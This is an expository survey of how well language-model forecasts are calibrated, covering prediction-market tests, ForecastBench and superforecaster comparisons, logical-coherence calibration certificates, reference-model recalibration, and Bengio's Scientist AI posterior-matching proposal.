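In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, without any news or market prices. The questions had been settled either by the end of 2024 or after June 2025. On the later ones, four Claude models had squared losses of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency. The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones. About 480 of the 1,152 later questions were settled before the training cutoff of one Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, so not all of them were new to it. The two Opus models had almost no such overlap.

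Li and colleagues split the loss of the Opus forecasts into its parts.

| | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Outcome variance | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Squared loss | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Calibration was better on events the model couldn't have read about. The typical gap between forecast and frequency, which is the square root of the calibration error, was about 11 percentage points instead of 15. But resolution fell, and the models' errors became more alike, which Li and colleagues attribute to forecasts that all stay close to the overall frequency. Forecasting this way produces good calibration without much knowledge of the events. The improvement could also be partly due to chance, because the margins of error for the two periods overlap and the questions were different.

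Li and colleagues also cite a contrary result from KalshiBench, a 2025 test on 300 questions from another betting site. Nel found that leading models were systematically overconfident and that most did worse than if they had always forecast the overall frequency. The two findings are partly compatible, because a squared calibration error doesn't show whether forecasts were too extreme or too timid. Together they show that calibration on one set of new events doesn't guarantee calibration on another.

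### Comparisons with human forecasters

The systems that compete with the best human forecasters search for news, combine several models and often adjust the resulting forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, describes a system that statistically recalibrates its forecasts to correct the biases of language models. Such a system can therefore be better calibrated than the models it uses.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its questions are about future events. Some follow fixed templates and concern statistical series, such as share prices, while others come from prediction markets. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the benchmark scores forecasts by squared loss adjusted for difficulty, on a scale where a perfect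 forecast gets 100% and an uninformed guess gets 50%.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which involve more one-off events. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the comparison with newer systems relies on statistical extrapolation.

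That spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had disputed earlier claims of parity between AI systems and superforecasters. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, put the squared loss on market questions at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system. It also reported that four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March, but that three of them had dropped below by April, as more questions were settled.

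Another objection, for people and machines alike, is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which is itself a probability. A forecaster that copied the price would be as well calibrated as the market without knowing anything about the events. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 442 forecasters that had done worse than the price they were given. No forecaster had reliably done better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

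Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs its own contest and hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sides gave to the actual outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of the ten best systems scored −0.26 per question against ten professionals, a difference well within chance. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

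All these comparisons measure accuracy, not who is better calibrated. Forecasters with equal scores could still differ in calibration, as the base-rate forecaster and the one who said 0.9 or 0.1 did. Publishing the calibration error and the resolution separately, as Li and colleagues do for Opus, would settle the question.

### Calibration within topics

Few of these experiments check calibration within groups of questions.

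| Source | Questions new to the model | Calibration on them | Groups checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Tasks other than trivia | Poor, mostly too low | Tasks |
| Igoe and colleagues | A third field of biology | Carried over | Fields |
| *CALIBER* | Other question sets | Mostly better than with rival methods | Question sets |
| *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* | Open conjectures | Far too high | Ranges of forecasts only |
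| Li and colleagues | Later events | Better than on earlier events | None |

Li and colleagues give the squared loss by topic. On the same 34 questions about geopolitics, it was 0.102 for Opus 4.1 and 0.229 for the newer Opus 4.6, but these totals don't show which model was better calibrated. With only 34 questions, the frequency of the event has a standard error of about 8 percentage points even if every question gets the same forecast.

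EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a larger test of this kind on human forecasts, covering about a million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The combined forecasts generally matched how often events happened within each of 12 subject areas, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential ones.

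Most of the evidence on real events also comes from one kind of question, about whether something will happen by a certain date. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI systems equal to or better than top humans at such questions, and asks how quickly this success fades on other kinds. His first example is a conditional forecast of how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody will see how the market would have behaved had they won.

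## Questions whose answers are never observed

No one can observe how the stock market would have responded to an election result that never happened, or what effect any action not taken would have had. Intentions are hidden too. A man who sells a used car without mentioning a fault may have meant to deceive the buyer, and only he knows whether he did. People can also dispute some claims forever, such as that a certain war was justified, because no event would settle them.

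Calibration still has a meaning for the car sellers, because 70% of those to whom a forecaster gives a 70% probability of deceit should have meant to deceive, but no examiner can count how many did. For the stock market, calibration makes sense only if there is a fact about what would have happened, and for the disputed claim, only if the claim is true or false. An examiner could test the forecaster on similar questions with known answers, but would have to assume that it makes similar errors on the questions whose answers are hidden.

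If we never observe the outcomes, we can't prove that a forecaster's answers to a single uncertain question are miscalibrated. We can always imagine a world in which a weighted coin decides whether each seller intends to deceive, with the forecast as the probability of deceit, and in that world the forecaster is calibrated. Evidence for or against the forecasts therefore has to come from something other than the outcomes of that question.

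### Consistency between related answers

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 every day and, when asked separately, also gives 0.6 to no rain. If it rains on a share $q$ of the days, the first forecast is off by $|0.6-q|$ and the second by $|0.6-(1-q)| = |q-0.4|$. Whatever $q$ is,

$$|0.6-q| + |q-0.4| \ge 0.2.$$

We therefore know, without any weather records, that the forecaster is miscalibrated. The same calculation works for "the seller meant to deceive" and "the seller did not mean to deceive".

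A bettor can turn this inconsistency into a Dutch book by selling the forecaster a 1-euro ticket on each event for 60 cents. His sure profit of 0.20 euros equals the smallest possible sum of the two errors. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) extends this idea to any finite list of logically related questions about a case. The bettor never learns the outcomes, so he values each set of bets at the least it could earn in any possible world. If the answers take only finitely many values, his largest average profit equals the smallest calibration error that any pattern of outcomes could produce. Kato calls such a lower bound a *certificate*. The certificate averages the errors over the questions instead of adding them, so the bound for the two rain questions is 0.1.

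The size of the bound depends on which kind of calibration the examiner tests. An example from Kato, adapted here to rain, has four equally common kinds of day.

| Kind of day | Answer to "Will it rain?" | Answer to "Will it stay dry?" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 |

The answers to each question average 0.5, so comparing averages reveals nothing.

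Under ordinary calibration, the forecaster does best if it rains exactly when the answer to "Will it rain?" is 1. The answers to that question are then perfectly calibrated, and so are the answers of 0.5 for staying dry, since half of those days are dry. But every day given a 0.75 chance of staying dry is dry, and every day given a 0.25 chance is wet, so these answers are off by 0.25. The average error over all days and both questions is 1/16, and no other pattern of weather makes it smaller.

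An examiner can also use the answer to one question as side information for the other. The two answers add up to 0.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 1.25 on the four kinds of day, while the frequencies of rain and dry weather always add up to 1, so the average error given this side information is at least 3/16. Someone who measures the inconsistency on each day and reports it as the ordinary calibration error therefore reports three times the ordinary error that can be proved from the answers.

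If only days A and B occurred, the answers would be inconsistent every day, yet each could still be calibrated among the days on which it was given. But a small change in the answers can make calibration impossible. If the forecaster says 0.499 on day A and 0.501 on day B instead of 0.5, each answer identifies the kind of day, and the smallest possible error jumps from 0 to just over 0.25. Kato therefore computes the certificates with a bettor whose stakes may change only gradually as the answers change, like the sceptic whom a defensive forecaster can always keep from making money. The resulting bounds are smaller but don't jump, and they are positive whenever the exact bound is.

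### Certificates in practice

Kato tested four classifiers, including a commercial system, on a collection of news articles and a collection of encyclopedia entries. Each classifier chose a topic for each text and gave separate probabilities that each topic was right and that it was wrong. After a pilot, seven of the eight combinations of classifier and collection went on to the final test. All seven certificates were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194, and each became positive within 170 to 1,580 texts.

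The correct topics were known, so Kato could compare the certificates with estimates of the actual calibration error. The certificates ranged from about half to nine tenths of those estimates. That is a good result for a method that doesn't use the correct answers, but it depends on how much of a classifier's error appears as inconsistency.

A forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong, as in Kato's counterexample of a forecaster whose answers always fit together but have nothing to do with the outcomes. For example, someone who gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.99 and dry weather 0.01 every day has a certificate of zero. So does a forecaster who gives every car seller a 90% probability of deceit and a 10% probability of honesty. A zero certificate therefore shows only that a forecaster has not been refuted, not that she is calibrated.

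Even a positive certificate doesn't show which answer is wrong. If a forecaster gives probability 0.6 to both rain and dry weather, only the answer about dry weather is wrong when it rains on 60% of days, and only the answer about rain is wrong when it rains on 40%.

Making the answers consistent does not ensure calibration either. Changing 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the total squared loss from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not it rains, and moving to the nearest consistent answers never increases that loss. But suppose again that only days A and B occur, with rain on every day B and no day A, so that both answers are calibrated. The nearest consistent answers are 0.25 and 0.75 on day A, and 0.75 and 0.25 on day B. Moving to them lowers the total squared loss from 0.25 to 0.125, but every answer is now off by 0.25.

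The certificates also require the examiner to state the logical relations correctly. They cover only unconditional events, and Kato leaves out conditional questions, such as how likely a crash would be if the Democrats won.

### Borrowing calibration from another model

A second forecaster can provide evidence that is missing from the first one's answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a strong but miscalibrated *primary* model using a weaker *reference* model that it assumes is calibrated.

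In their example, the two models estimate the probability that an investment will double in value. The primary model's estimate is 10% for half of the investments and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The reference model's estimate is always 50%. If the reference model is calibrated, half of the investments double, so the primary model's estimates are too low on average.

The method moves the primary model's forecasts to the nearest set of frequencies that could go with them if the reference is calibrated. Here the two frequencies must average 50%, so with squared loss the method changes 10% to 20% and 70% to 80%. As long as half of all the investments double, this lowers the squared loss by exactly 0.01, however the successes divide between the two groups. If all the successes were in the group marked 20%, the corrected forecasts would still be very bad, though slightly better than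 the originals.

Kong and colleagues call two forecasters *mutually calibrated* if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. They prove that their method can guarantee an improvement exactly when the two are not mutually calibrated. The pressure and place forecasters often disagree, but they are mutually calibrated because both are calibrated on the weather record, so using one as the reference would leave the other unchanged.

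The guarantee weakens if the reference is itself miscalibrated. Kong and colleagues show that the loss falls by at least

$$A - B\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $A$ is the gain guaranteed with a perfect reference, $\varepsilon$ is the reference's calibration error and $B$ depends on how far the method moves the forecasts. In the investment example, the gain disappears if only 45% of the investments double, and below 45% the correction does harm.

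The experiments used three families of open language models with 8 billion parameters. In each family, the post-trained model was the primary and the base model was the reference, since post-training tends to make models overconfident. The method learned its corrections from the two models' answers to multiple-choice questions, without the answer key. The table gives the expected calibration error for questions on academic subjects (MMLU-Redux) and on everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA).

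| Model and questions | Base model | Post-trained model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, academic | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3, everyday | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 |
| LLaMA-3.1, academic | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| LLaMA-3.1, everyday | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Ministral-3, academic | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |
| Ministral-3, everyday | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

The corrected models kept the accuracy of the post-trained ones. Calibration improved least for LLaMA, whose base model gave unusually many low-confidence answers and so provided less information. An earlier method that also needs no answer key reached an error of 0.045 for LLaMA on the academic questions. The error fell much less when Kong and colleagues replaced the base model with a reference that gave every option the same probability, so the base models were providing useful information.

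These questions all had known answers, and the evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from earlier tests with answer keys. Without such evidence, Kong and colleagues suggest using a small set of answered questions to choose a reference model. Nobody can assemble that set for hidden intentions. Someone who used a reference model to correct forecasts about car sellers would therefore have to assume that it is calibrated on intentions, which is the same assumption they doubt for the primary model.

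### A target that exists without an observed answer

A Bayesian defines the right answer to a hidden question by what the evidence supports. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to train an AI system, called Scientist AI, on this definition. Its central predictor, $Q$, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and outputs $Q(y \mid x)$, its probability that $y$ is true. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop the system, gives the example of an output of 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

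The target for $Q$ is the *posterior*

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $D_n$ is a data set of $n$ observations, and $P_0$ is the *prior*, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. The prior covers a vast range of causal models, which are computer programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on its causes.

A small calculation shows how this works for an intention. Suppose the prior probability that a car seller means to deceive is 0.5. Deceitful sellers leave a known fault out of the advertisement 80% of the time, and honest sellers forget to mention it 20% of the time. If a seller leaves out the fault, the posterior probability of deceit is

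$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

The calculation requires no record of any seller's intention.

To handle contested claims, Bengio and colleagues distinguish what people say from what is true. They would record measurements, proven theorems and the results of computations in the data set as facts, and almost everything else as acts of communication, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". This record is true even though the claim is false. Whether the claim is true becomes a hidden variable, and $Q$ has to estimate the probability that it is, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why someone made the claim.

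Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can still agree on whether a particular person said "torture is wrong". $Q$ can therefore learn from the remark without anyone having to settle that dispute, but this doesn't establish a correct probability for the moral claim itself. They accept this limit and offer their accuracy argument only for claims that have a definite truth value.

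Causal models also apply to actions that nobody took. If a model has an equation for each variable, we can replace one equation with a chosen value for its variable and calculate what follows. Bengio and colleagues require $Q$ to predict what would happen if its own predictions were released, for example how a market would react to a published price forecast.

### Epistemic caution

The accuracy argument aims mainly to rule out confident answers that the posterior doesn't support. Choose a small number $\rho$. A question counts as a failure if

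$$Q > 1-\tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n < 1-\rho, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n > \rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. It has *epistemic caution* if, for every $\rho$, the share of failures among the questions people ask it goes to zero as training continues.

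This follows directly from an assumption about training. Let $Q_t$ be the predictor after $t$ steps. Bengio and colleagues assume that there are margins $\delta_t$, shrinking to zero, such that the share of deployed questions with

$$|Q_t(y \mid x) - P_n(y \mid x)| > \delta_t$$

also goes to zero. In every failure, $Q_t$ and $P_n$ differ by more than $\rho/2$. Once $\delta_t$ is smaller than $\rho/2$, every failure is therefore one of the questions on which the two differ by more than $\delta_t$, and the share of those questions goes to zero.

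The proof is short because the assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues support the assumption by requiring a training objective whose only minimum is $P_n$. But a program that chooses from a limited family of rules may not reach that minimum, just as the S-shaped curves couldn't fit two jumps in frequency. The paper describes requirements for a system and reports no trained predictor that meets them.

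We can infer little about a probability such as 0.3 from caution about answers near 0 or 1. Bengio (2025) explains how to turn an uncertain statement into a definite one in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk given before the paper. "Harm will occur" may have no answer yet, but "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95" is already true or false, because the prior and the data determine the posterior. Likewise, "the posterior probability that this seller meant to deceive is below 0.3" is already true or false. If $Q$ is known to be within 0.02 of $P_n$ and outputs 0.25, it is true.

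### The posterior and the world

None of this yet connects $Q$ with frequencies. Let $q$ be the actual share of deceitful sellers among those with the same evidence. Then

$$|Q - q| \le |Q - P_n| + |P_n - q|.$$

Training $Q$ to match the posterior reduces only the first term on the right. Suppose that the 80% and 20% rates of leaving out the fault are correct, but only 10% of sellers are deceitful. Then $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or 31%, of the sellers who leave out the fault are deceitful. A predictor that exactly matched the posterior based on the prior of 0.5 would have perfect epistemic caution, but its probability of 0.8 would be 49 percentage points too high.

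More data would help if we knew that 80% of deceitful sellers and 20% of other sellers leave out the fault. If 10% of sellers are deceitful, 26% of all sellers leave it out, and a Bayesian who saw this rate in many advertisements would move their probability that a seller is deceitful from 50% towards 10%. But if the 80% and 20% are unknown, two quite different models can predict the same 26%.

| | First model | Second model |
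|---|---|---|
| Share of sellers who are deceitful | 10% | 50% |
| Deceitful sellers who leave out the fault | 80% | 50% |
| Honest sellers who leave out the fault | 20% | 2% |
| All sellers who leave out the fault | 26% | 26% |
| Probability of deceit, given the omission | 31% | 96% |

Counting omissions can never distinguish these models, so the posterior given these counts will always depend on each model's prior weight. Only other evidence, such as private messages or what sellers do when a buyer asks about faults, could distinguish them.

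Two of the paper's assumptions are meant to connect $P_n$ with the world. The first is that at least one causal model in the class is correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it gives the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a computer program can express every known scientific theory. The second is that every future event arises by the same mechanism as some past event. This allows frequencies to change as long as the underlying laws don't. If a warmer sea makes coastal rain more common, past weather data can still inform a model that includes sea temperature. Bengio and colleagues also require that, in the limit, the data reveal everything about the correct model that observable facts could reveal.

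Even these assumptions don't ensure that a posterior from a finite data set matches the frequencies. Like any coherent forecaster in Dawid's theorem, the posterior assigns probability 1 to its own long-run calibration, and this certainty comes from the prior. Bengio and colleagues say that $P_n$ can be mistaken if the prior is bad, the model class is wrong or there is too little data. They use "honest" to mean that $Q$'s outputs reflect what the evidence supports, given the prior, and are not chosen to influence anyone.

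*Posterior fidelity* is how close a forecaster's answers are to an exact posterior. It is easier to test than calibration on hidden facts because an examiner can invent a problem and calculate the correct posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models answering without reasoning violate Bayes' rule, while current reasoning models calculate the posteriors in these problems exactly and stay consistent over ten or more pieces of data. With tools, they also give good approximations when an exact calculation is infeasible. So for these problems, the first term in the inequality is already small. The second term depends on whether the problem describes the world correctly, and nobody has supplied the right prior for the car sellers.

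### Replies on finite data and on meaning

Bengio and colleagues say that their accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computing. In practice, nobody can calculate the posterior over all causal models, and data sets are finite. The predictor can still improve an estimate by averaging over several possible explanations of the evidence. Users can leave a safety margin for the remaining error, and the system can decline to answer when its uncertainty is large.

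A margin requires an estimate of how far $Q$ is from $P_n$, and the paper leaves measuring this error to future work. The margin also doesn't cover errors in $P_n$. The paper states that its theorems don't settle whether a finite data set contains enough information for the posterior to recognise a danger.

Another objection is that training can't directly correct how $Q$ interprets "the seller meant to deceive" if nobody ever observes whether this is true. $Q$ might come to interpret it as "most people would accuse the seller of deceit", which can be true even when the seller didn't mean to deceive.

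Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden statement must help explain many observations at once. The words "meant to deceive" occur in accusations, denials, translations and court judgments, and the statement is logically connected to many others. A predictor that gave the words a strange meaning would need a more complicated account of all this evidence, and the prior favours simple accounts. Where the evidence leaves the meaning unclear, $Q$ should report more uncertainty.

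They present this as a premise to test, for example by checking whether $Q$ gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations and compatible answers to contradictory statements. These consistency checks have the same weakness as Kato's certificates, because a predictor that consistently confused deceit with the appearance of deceit could pass them all. When someone at the talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named a drift in the meaning of hidden variables. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out.
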